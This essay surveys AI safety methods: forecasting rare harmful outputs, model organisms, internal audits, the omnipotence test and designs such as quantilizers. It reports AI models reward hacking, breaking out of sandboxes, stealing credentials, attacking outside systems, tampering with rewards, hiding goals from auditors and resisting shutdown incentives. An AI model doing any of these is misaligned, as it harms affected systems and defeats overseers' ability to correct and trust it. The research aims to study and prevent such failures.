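For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

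| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries, each asked once, would probably produce no harmful answer. A million queries would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 times it is asked.

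The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. Far out in a Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a given value falls exponentially as that value rises, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. But the theory describes a limit, and ten scores from a small test cannot show that the scores are close to that limit. If the tail changes shape beyond the tested range, the forecast will be wrong, and the test data may not reveal the change.

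In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, seeking information about how to make or use it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were mostly so small that the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

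Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling enough answers to estimate the chance of any harmful answer takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this by steering a model toward harmful answers, then estimating how often the original model would give them.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined cases where the later queries include a rare kind that the test lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast can be far too low. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The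 forecasts were too low for all eleven language models. In one of the worse cases, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although it extended only from 250 prompts to about 2,000.

They argue that no forecaster can fix this if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, so they train the model itself to make its worst scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 without making the model riskier. Such training can correct only the errors that appear in its training data.

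Even an accurate forecast covers only the same model answering more queries, not a more capable model or the same model with new tools. The method also works only for failures that have near misses. In the toy case where one option in a million is disastrous, the other options are all harmless and show no sign of it, so a line fitted to the highest scores would not predict it.

### Training a model to have the flaw

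If no existing model comes close to a failure, researchers can make one that does. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this in the 2023 piece *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, borrowing biologists' term for the fruit flies and mice they study in place of humans. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence at the time for the most worrying failures, in which an AI deceives the people who train it. They suggested that a model might need several abilities at once to do this, so researchers could supply the missing ones. For example, they could tell a model whether it was in training or in use, and see whether it behaved differently in the two situations.

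Such a demonstration proves less the more help the model gets. If researchers train a model to deceive, they show only that it can deceive. A failure that appears under ordinary training is evidence that developers could produce it by accident, and one that survives training designed to prevent it is stronger evidence. The proposal is to start with a lot of help and gradually remove it. If standard safety training removed the deception from every model that researchers had built to deceive, treacherous turns would look less likely.

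Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe one of the more realistic attempts in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew had exploitable flaws. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer who made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

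The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the flaws. In simulated security exercises, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole login details and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The starting model never made an unauthorized attack in these exercises. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

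In tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaving would not earn a high score, Hacker-Opus appeared well aligned. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. They concluded that it would be very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that anything was wrong. The model's makers knew about the flaw, but its clean record in these tests revealed little about it.

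The comparison with the starting model does not by itself separate the effects of the exploits from those of so much additional training. A broader problem, which the 2023 proposal acknowledges, is that a flaw created on purpose may work differently from one that arises naturally, so a fix for the first may not work on the second. The proposal recommends inducing the same failure in many ways and trusting only conclusions that hold across all of them. Researchers can also build only the flaws they have thought of, and only in existing models. Hacker-Opus shows what a model of its class does when it has computer access and seeks high scores, but a more capable model could have options that nobody included in the simulation.

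Model organisms are also useful for checking whether safety audits work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a human and an automated auditor examine five models. The auditors correctly identified the three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. This result may not extend to a treacherous turn, which depends on concealment, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

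### Evidence from inside the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a model to hide its goal. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on invented documents about 52 unusual biases in the reward models that score AI answers. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend films or state numbers with needless decimal places. Further training made the model act on these biases, including some left out of that stage. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit any of this.

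An automated interrogator then got almost no confessions from the model, even when the researchers told the interrogator the secret beforehand. So they examined the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates it into many features, each active on only some inputs. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that became active when the model recommended a film, added a decimal place or urged people to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had connected these habits to what it had read about reward models.

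However, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the feature is active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms, so its label would not have revealed the hidden goal. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an audit team that had to find the goal unaided.

Internal evidence was also inconclusive when Anthropic assessed a set of real incidents in 2026. Four Claude models had attacked outside computer systems during security exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malware to a public code repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Analysis of its internal activity "weakly suggested" that some of these statements did not match its internal state or overstated its confidence.

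Anthropic learned more by rerunning the model from points in the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Some of the company's new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

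Better tools may make evidence from inside a network much stronger, but they can detect only what is already there. That could include a concealed goal, but not a failure that comes purely from the system having more options.

### Reasoning where tests cannot reach

For failures of that kind, Yudkowsky recommends theory. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* starts from the prediction of many context disasters and argues that people who rely on observation will miss important kinds of them, so somebody has to work these out in advance. Yudkowsky accepts that some will be hard to foresee, but he thinks people should still try. The predictions don't all have to be right. If even one predicted treacherous turn is real, developers who wait to see it will see it too late.

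The article is an unfinished draft, with a note to the author where its examples should be. Its last argument shows that foreseeing such failures would be valuable, but not that anyone can do so reliably. If theorists issued a hundred warnings and only one was correct, developers would not know which to act on.

The Go experiments show how theory can both help and mislead. Wang and colleagues knew before they started that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in such a complex game. But they could not deduce from this what the weak spots were, and they needed a trained attacker to find the ring. Other theory was falsely reassuring. Idealized versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training only resembled those versions and lacked their guarantee.

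Christiano commented under Arbital's article that critics often object to particular predicted problems rather than to the practice of predicting them. They tend to say that people can deal with a problem when it arrives. He thought this response had some force because many of the problems come with no explicit model. For example, some worry that researchers don't understand how an AI should reason about itself. He wrote that nobody had clearly described a possible state of AI capabilities in which this gap would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would be an argument that the problem might be critical and would help establish exactly what it is.

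Some of the predictions meet this standard better than others. The formula for wider options gives a condition for failure. In the smile example, the required abilities can also be named, since the AI has to know that a euphoric drug exists and be able to give it to people. Neither predicts how capable a real system would have to be. There is no general condition for failures that come from heavier computation alone.

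Testers would also know what tests to build if they had an explicit model. Anthropic had no warning of the 2026 incidents from its pre-release audits, and it later identified a test it had never run, a security exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Testers could have run this without a stronger AI model if someone had worked out in advance that the combination might matter.

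## What is the omnipotence test?

The omnipotence test is a thought experiment for finding edge-case failures in an AI design before building it. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last updated April 2016), Yudkowsky tells designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the AI would then cause a catastrophe, people's safety has depended on its ignorance or weakness, and the designers should write a different program.

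An AI can pass by continuing to do what people want or by failing safely. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be no design that could use unlimited power well, or even safely. To fail safely, the program only has to detect that something very strange has happened, save its state to disk and stop. Suppose the smile-maximizer halts whenever it generates a kind of plan that its programmers have not approved. It would pass, even though its goal is still bad. Without that check, it would fill its surroundings with tiny faces and fail. The test is for AIs that act in the real world, so a chess program that can only choose legal moves doesn't need to pass it.

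For an AI that maximizes a proxy U, the test comes down to a single outcome. Let Ω be the set of all possible outcomes, and x* the one with the highest U:

x* = argmax U(x), for x in Ω.

An omniscient AI makes no mistakes about U, and an omnipotent one can reach everything in Ω, so an AI that is both will bring about x*. The designers then have to judge whether V(x*), the true value of that outcome, is catastrophic. They need to understand U well enough to see where its maximum lies, but they don't need to forecast how fast the option space will grow.

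An acceptable x* does not prove that the AI is safe with less power. Suppose ordinary helpful work scores 1 on U, drugging everybody scores 5, and a flourishing civilization scores 10. An omnipotent AI would choose the civilization, and a weak one would do helpful work. But an AI that could get the drug and not yet build the civilization would drug everybody. Yudkowsky's wording also covers this case, because he wants the AI to stay harmless or fail safely whatever knowledge or capability it gains.

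### Why an impossible case matters

The test is useful even if nobody expects an omnipotent AI, because it reveals where a safety argument assumes that the AI can't learn some fact or carry out some plan. Yudkowsky thinks designers will find it hard to be very confident about how powerful an advanced AI is or how fast it can act. Even a correct estimate may not stay correct for long. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that developers who rely on limited capability for safety will have strong incentives to make the AI more capable. Limits on access can also fail by accident, as they did in the 2026 incidents with the Claude models.

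Arbital's *AI safety mindset* adds a reason that applies to any system that searches. An AI that fails the test prefers some unacceptable outcome to every outcome people would accept, so it may look for ways to bring that outcome about. A limit that would keep the outcome from happening by chance may not stop a system that is trying to get around it.

### The rocket comparison

Yudkowsky compares a design that fails the test to a rocket program that would crash and make the engines explode if four planets lined up. He says NASA would treat this as a major bug even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, because a correct program never blows up the rocket, and a failure in one odd case shows that the code handles some general case wrongly. *AI safety mindset* also cites OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security flaw, however unusual the cause.

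The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, fits the comparison closely. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that engineers had searched the guidance software for operations that could crash it and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The failure never occurred on Ariane 4, which used nearly the same software. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and one of the three unprotected variables went over its limit. The backup and main guidance computers shut down within about 0.05 seconds of each other, and the rocket broke up.

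One could find this flaw without knowing Ariane 5's trajectory, by asking what the code would do if the variable took any value at all. The engineers had in effect asked that question and answered it correctly, but then decided that the dangerous values would not occur.

NASA's record fits the comparison less well. The space shuttle's computers could not handle a change of year in flight, because they went on to day 366 when other systems went back to day 1. NASA avoided flying then. According to Fox News' *Shuttle Discovery Moved to Launch Pad NASA Worries About Computer Glitch*, NASA had never had a shuttle in space on December 31 or January 1. Nextgov's *Shuttle's clock could mean bad time for space program* (2006) reports that NASA had seen no reason to change the software, because it had always had enough time to avoid the holidays.

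When NASA did look for a solution, Moses (2007), in *Space Shuttle Program Year-End Roll-Over (YERO)*, advised against removing the flaw completely, because that would have meant changing timing functions that every flight relied on, at high cost and risk. He recommended a small software change and a manual procedure for resetting the clocks, although there would still be periods when the shuttle could not be in flight over the new year.

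NASA could knowingly live with a bug that depended on the calendar because it knew when the new year would come and chose its own launch dates. A NASA official also said that the problem did not affect flight safety. Developers of a much stronger AI cannot predict in this way when a flaw will be triggered, and the AI may be working against their precautions. The NASA comparison offers good advice about flaws with catastrophic results and unpredictable triggers, but NASA does not always follow that advice itself. *AI safety mindset* limits the advice in a similar way, and accepts that the developers of a word processor might wait for a customer to complain.

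### How to apply the test

The designers list every point where their argument for the AI's safety depends on the AI not knowing something, being too slow or lacking access to something. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* recommends stating such assumptions openly, because people may need to debate each one. The designers then work out what the AI would do without these limits. If it would cause a catastrophe, they change the design so that the AI behaves well or stops, and go through the list again.

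Suppose the designers of the smile-maximizer think it is safe for three reasons: it has never heard of euphoric drugs, it has no connection to a pharmacy, and they review its plans every evening before it can carry them out. If they remove any one or two of these limits, the remaining ones still prevent harm. Harm occurs only when they remove all three. The omnipotence test checks that case directly, without going through the other seven combinations.

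Removing all the limits at once can miss failures that occur only at intermediate levels of power, as in the example with scores of 1, 5 and 10. Ideally, designers would also check every combination of limits, but ten limits give 1,024 combinations.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, includes the argument that an AI cannot be faking good behavior if it doesn't understand that it is an AI and that people would shut it down for behaving badly. The guide rates it as strong in practicality and maximum strength but weak in scalability. To apply the omnipotence test to this argument, a designer assumes that the AI does understand both things. The argument then gives no reason to expect good behavior. The AI might still behave well, but the designer needs another reason to trust it.

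A program's behavior is easiest to work out when someone has written down its goal. In a standard exercise at MIRI, new researchers wrote a simple program that would do something useful, or else destroy the world, if it ran on a computer with unlimited processing power. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do.

A trained network may have no written goal to examine. Christiano, commenting on *AI safety mindset*, found it defensible to assume that a maximizer might maximize extremely well, but much more speculative to assume that training a system to do something impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence. Designers who apply the test to a trained network therefore need evidence about what it has learned, as well as a description of what they trained it to do.

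#### Who presses pause

Yudkowsky's own example concerns an AI that suddenly becomes more capable. In one design, programmers watch for unexpected gains and press a pause button when they see one. This works only if

time to notice + time to react < time the AI needs to do harm.

If the programmers need ten minutes in total and the AI needs an hour, they have 50 minutes to spare. If a later version needs only five minutes, the button is useless. In the omnipotence test, the AI needs no time, so this design always fails.

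In the other design, the AI itself detects that it has gained a capability nobody has approved, and it pauses until a programmer approves using it. The check comes before the AI uses the capability, so how quickly the AI could do harm afterward no longer matters. Yudkowsky recommends this design even if a sudden gain in capability seems improbable and nobody has ever seen one.

He makes the same point about lists of permitted and forbidden plans. When new options open up, an AI with a narrow list of permitted plans takes none of them until its users extend the list. A list of forbidden plans gives no such protection, because of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

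The self-pausing design assumes that the AI will recognize a new capability, that it has no reason to hide the capability or talk its programmers into approving it, and that stopping is safe. Ariane 5's guidance computers stopped when they detected an error, as their specification required. The inquiry board called this decision fatal, because nobody can restart such a system in flight, and recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead. Similarly, an AI running a power grid might need to hand over control before it stopped in order to fail safely.

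A 2026 proposal shows how hard these assumptions are to remove. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer considers giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down, and making shutdown easy for any AI with dangerous abilities. He sketches a proof that nobody would then create a dangerous AI, but the proof assumes, among other things, that developers foresee all the dangerous abilities and that capabilities don't jump too far between evaluations.

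### Avoiding a contest with the AI

Yudkowsky's test is a special case of the non-adversarial principle, the rule against building a computation that looks for ways to hurt people and then trying to stop it. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that if a plan relies on the AI looking for an escape and finding none, the designers have to anticipate every route the AI might think of. For example, an AI without a network connection might send phone signals by varying how it uses its memory. Designers can block that route once they think of it, but they can't be confident they have thought of all the others. *AI safety mindset* gives a similar example from computer security. Even if a program provably gives only yes or no answers to password attempts, an attacker might work out the password from how long the program takes to reject wrong guesses.

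The article also argues that a search for harmful plans wastes computing power even if it finds nothing, since programmers are responsible for every computation their machine performs. This argument is weaker, because the harmful search may be part of a useful one. Arbital concedes that an AI that searches generally for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is smart enough, also search for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off.

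Programmers who try to remove this incentive tend to create another. If they give the AI the goal that an off-switch should exist, it has an incentive to stop people from pressing the switch. Adding the goal that people press the switch whenever they wish to gives it an incentive to stop them from wishing to. Giving it the goal of shutting down once somebody has pressed the switch creates an incentive to build a second AI to get the coffee. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

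In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky suggests aiming for an AI that leaves its safety measures alone, a more modest goal than an AI that wants them to work even better. An AI enthusiastic about its off-switch might act on its own ideas of what a switch should do. However, complete indifference is not enough if the AI rewrites its own code, because an indifferent AI would tend to leave the safety measures out of the next version.

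#### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* divides safety measures into three types. They lead to different results if an AI unexpectedly gets internet access.

| Type of measure | How it is supposed to work | Result of unexpected internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI wants to do the right thing and understands what that is | It uses the internet to do good |
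| Limiting | The AI does not think or act in areas where its goals may be wrong | It does nothing online until its programmers approve |
| Opposing | People try to stop an AI that would do harm if it could | The barrier has failed, and the AI may do harm |

Arbital advises designers to plan as if the AI will get internet access "on some random Tuesday." To pass the omnipotence test, a design therefore has to rely on directing or limiting. Designers should still keep the AI disconnected in case they have made a mistake, just as engineers build a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they don't intend the core to melt. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky recommends designing the AI as if such barriers did not exist and treating them only as backstops. Estimates of the AI's real abilities are useful for deciding which barriers to build.

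Safety researchers have not always been able to follow this order. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concluded that a developer could not yet base a safety case mainly on evidence that an AI lacked harmful goals, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong argument for this. It advised relying mostly on what Yudkowsky would call backstops, with evidence that the AI was unable to carry out a harmful scheme or that people could control it.

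### Robustness to scale

In 2018 Garrabrant proposed a closely related standard called robustness to scaling up. A design meets it if the design's safety does not depend on the AI being limited in power. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which he wrote with Abram Demski, suggests checking for this by imagining that the AI really did maximize the function it optimizes, and cites Yudkowsky for the idea. Garrabrant also proposed two companion standards, which cover failures that a simple version of the omnipotence test can miss.

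A system is robust to scaling down if it still fails safely when it has less power than its designers expected. For example, an AI might be safe if it learned human values very precisely, but get steadily worse as its knowledge of them became less precise. Someone who imagined the AI as omniscient would miss this problem, because an omniscient AI would know human values precisely.

A system is robust to relative scale if its safety does not depend on its parts being about equally capable. Suppose one part of an AI proposes plans and another checks them. If the proposer becomes much more capable than the checker, it can find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots, much as the trained attackers exploited KataGo's. A designer who imagined both parts as omniscient would miss this problem as well, because an omniscient checker would catch every bad plan.

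In a comment on Arbital, Christiano asked whether the omnipotence test covers a case in which only one part of a system becomes omniscient. Yudkowsky said it does, and that the design should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. Christiano thought this was ambitious and doubted that such large differences would go unnoticed.

### A requirement or a way to find bugs?

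People can take the omnipotence test literally, as a requirement that a design must meet before anyone relies on it, or as a heuristic for finding hidden assumptions, after which they decide whether each flaw is worth fixing. NASA's treatment of the shuttle's clock would be acceptable on the heuristic reading but not the literal one.

*Embedded Agency* treats robustness to scale more like a heuristic. A proposal without it may still be viable, but its designers need a strong reason to think the system has the right amount of power. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* might seem to support a similar reading of the omnipotence test, since it describes principles like the non-adversarial principle as broad wishes for the whole AI that have shaped narrower proposals.

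But Yudkowsky's own text mostly supports the literal reading. He wants designers to treat any predicted destructive behavior under unlimited power as a bug, and he says the difficulty of using such power safely is "no excuse" for building a design that fails. He even treats a lack of assured reliability in the omnipotent case as a sign of some more general flaw. The test is still milder than its name suggests, because he asks for a reasonable expectation of safety instead of a proof, and an AI that stops safely passes. An engineer can also use the test to find weak assumptions without accepting his rule that designers should fix every flaw it exposes.

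## Which AI designs pass the test and which fail?

The omnipotence test is easiest to apply to designs with a written goal and hardest for the language-model agents that companies deploy in 2026, whose goals came from training.

### A maximizer with penalty terms

This design chooses the option x with the highest value of

U(x) − P₁(x) − P₂(x) − … − Pₖ(x),

where U is the proxy and each P subtracts points for something the designers don't want. It is safe only while the AI fails to find a harmful option that scores well and that no penalty covers. An omnipotent AI would not fail to find one. The AI that kept finding new ways to give people drugs shows how this goes when each penalty names a particular kind of plan.

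Broader penalties have gaps too. In Arbital's cauldron example, the designers forbid the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material, which should be enough for four buckets of water but far too little for a flood. The AI can stay within that limit by building a small machine that builds other machines, which then flood the workplace.

A more ambitious idea is to penalize every large side effect without listing any. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a version in which the AI predicts how a few key features of the world would turn out if it carried out its plan and if it did nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions, so it counts benefits as well as damage. An AI told to build a house with little impact could reduce its penalty by keeping the owner out of the finished house, because living there would change the owner's life and the local economy. With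 unlimited power, it could keep everything except the house exactly as it would have been had the AI done nothing.

Taylor and colleagues suggest penalizing only those effects that do not follow from the house being there. They admit that this division is imperfect, since the penalty would miss a collapse that might result from bad design but would apply to harmless spending on materials. They would have the AI ask its operator about such cases. According to Arbital, some perverse solutions also have little impact in any ordinary sense, so even a good measure of impact would miss them.

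The design fails the test unless the penalties cover every harmful option the AI would otherwise choose. To guarantee that, designers would have to write down nearly everything people care about. Christiano replies that nobody would build such a machine, which makes this result less important but doesn't change it.

### A satisficer

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. The name covers two designs that behave differently.

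One design that fails is a cauldron-filling AI that maximizes its expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to its expected score, but the AI will accept any amount of damage to get that gain because nothing else affects the score.

An omnipotent AI with this design could fill the cauldron with certainty using four buckets, so flooding the workplace would no longer improve its chances. It would still fail the test, because every outcome with a full cauldron would score 1, including the catastrophic ones, and the AI would have no reason to avoid them. An AI that is less than certain of success also has a reason to take extreme measures, since they improve its chances. This push is strongest in an AI that is powerful but not quite omnipotent, so considering only the omnipotent case would underestimate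 the problem.

The other design accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, rather than looking for the highest score. Four buckets would meet that threshold, but so would the flood, and the AI chooses whichever it thinks of first. Bostrom suggested this approach, called satisficing, as a way to restrain an AI, and acknowledged this flaw. In Taylor and colleagues' example, an AI has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of 99.9%. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily meets the requirement.

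If the AI considered plans in random order, the risk could be modest. In the toy option space with one disastrous option in a million, a satisficer that accepts any score of at least 0.99 would choose the disaster about once in 10,000 runs. Real searches are not random, though. According to Arbital, the system can end up with an extreme plan if any one of its parts ranks plans by some score. For example, a part that suggests plans might try to save disk space and happen to favor the flood. The satisficer may also accept a plan to build a maximizer and leave the job to it.

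This second design depends on modest plans being easier to find than extreme ones. They often are for a weak AI, which needs more work to flood a building than to carry four buckets. An omnipotent AI can do both equally easily, so the design fails the test. A natural fix is to penalize an AI for using more intelligence than a task needs. Taylor and colleagues propose research on this, but they point out that nobody yet knows how to measure how hard a system is optimizing.

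### An AI restricted to approved plans

Designers can also list the kinds of plan the AI may use and rule out everything else until somebody approves it. Suppose the smile-maximizer may only tell jokes, answer questions and organize files. If it learns pharmacology, it still may not give people a drug, because that isn't on the list. An omnipotent version would pass the test because it would keep telling jokes and leave its new powers unused. This is why Arbital recommends narrow lists of permitted plans.

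It is hard to decide what belongs on the list because even "tell a joke" has edge cases. For example, an AI could write a message that contains a joke but also blackmails the reader into smiling.

Taylor and colleagues discuss an AI that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. A simple rule that fits all the examples may also accept extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The strictest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, so the AI can't make anything, because it can't copy one precisely enough. Designers want a rule in between, but it is unclear whether a natural one exists. Adding correctly labeled strange examples helps, but image classifiers trained this way still misclassified other strange examples.

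*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyzes a closely related design. A model produces several answers, a learned filter rejects the ones that look unsafe, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The design fails when that answer is unsafe. Returning nothing doesn't count as a failure, just as stopping safely doesn't in the omnipotence test. The risk depends on how often the model produces unsafe answers that the filter accepts, and on how high their reward scores go.

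Suppose one in 10,000 of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe, and such answers always score highest because they violate constraints that the others satisfy. If the system picks the highest-scoring of ten accepted answers, it returns an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. If it picks from 10,000, it does so 63% of the time. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but the failure rate rises because the system searches through more answers.

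A list of approved steps can also fail, because harmless steps, such as sending an email, ordering a chemical and hiring a courier, can add up to a harmful plan. The designers therefore have to understand and approve whole plans.

Supporters can answer that a narrow list keeps the AI out of most of the option space, where most of the errors are. According to Arbital, this does help, but a strong search may still find any flaw in the boundary. The design passes if its check on what counts as approved is right even for plans nobody has imagined.

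### A quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed limiting a search by tying it to a distribution of actions that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. Her design, called a quantilizer, ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%. At q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions the distribution contains.

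Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away all but the top fraction q and rescaling what remains multiplies each surviving probability by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be a cost that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

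E[cost under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[cost under the trusted distribution].

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as following the trusted distribution, even if the designers don't know what the hidden harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better in the worst case, given that actions from the trusted distribution do little harm on average.

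If the trusted distribution picks evenly among all the options in the toy option space, a quantilizer does as follows.

| q | Chance of disaster in one decision | Average V per decision | Chance of disaster in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.98 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | −0.01 | Almost 100% |

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses the bad option at most once in 10,000 decisions on average and achieves nearly twice the average value of imitation. But over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as designers turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

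Long plans are a worse problem than many separate decisions. If the AI quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1, it can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a person to carry out a given plan. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and at each one a person would take the harmful step one time in ten. The person would complete the plan once in 10 billion attempts, but the quantilizer would complete it every time if the harmful step always ranked highest. If the AI ranked whole plans at once instead, it would be at most 10 times as likely as a person to complete the harmful one.

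#### What omnipotence does to it

New knowledge changes which actions rank highest but does not loosen the bound. New options don't loosen it either, because an action with zero probability under the trusted distribution also has zero probability under the quantilizer. The design does well in both respects because its safety does not depend on the AI's ignorance.

However, actions that are safe for a person may not be safe for an AI with unlimited power. A person typing requests at a keyboard is fairly safe because the requests don't automatically come true. To quantilize over outcomes that the AI can bring about directly, designers would need to know what a trustworthy person would do with unlimited power, and they have no examples to learn from. If one in a hundred of that person's choices were catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make a catastrophic choice every time.

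Critics also ask whether a quantilizer might build a maximizer, as a satisficer might. MIRI answers that it will avoid doing so if such delegation would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people routinely hand tasks to AI agents, and a distribution based on what people do in 2026 would include plenty of delegation. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor.

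#### Finding a trusted distribution

Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of distribution the main problem. A random action from it has to be safe, and one from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. These requirements conflict on hard tasks. If people would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, q must be about one in a billion, and the bound allows a billion times the normal harm.

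One candidate, suggested in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is to prompt a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, sample several answers and return the best. This is close to the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues studied, and a similar bound applies. With n samples, any given answer is at most n times as likely to be returned as it is to be drawn in a single sample. This limits how much worse the results can get, but doesn't guarantee that they improve. The post warns that the model might portray someone who merely believes they are good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the ranking can also go wrong if the reward model is poor.

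Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also depends on a limit to how much good the proxy fails to count. Without that limit, the trusted actions might be acceptable on average only because some have large hidden benefits that offset the hidden harms of others. A quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones, so plain imitation has the better guarantee.

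Carey also compared quantilizers with maximizers and imitators in three video-game-like tasks, each with a misleading proxy. The maximizer exploited the proxy every time. In a walking task that rewarded leaning forward, it leaned forward and fell over, and in pinball it trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the walking task, clearly beat imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task the guarantee covered. So the experiments support quantilizing over maximizing, but give much less reason to prefer it to imitation.

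Nobody has settled how to build a quantilizer at scale. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called training one an open problem.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could assist scientists, or act as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

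*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. The omnipotence test removes every limit on intelligence and affordances, so the design can pass only if it really lacks goals. Without goals, it has no outcome x* to bring about, and even if it knew everything, it would have no reason to use its power in one direction over another.

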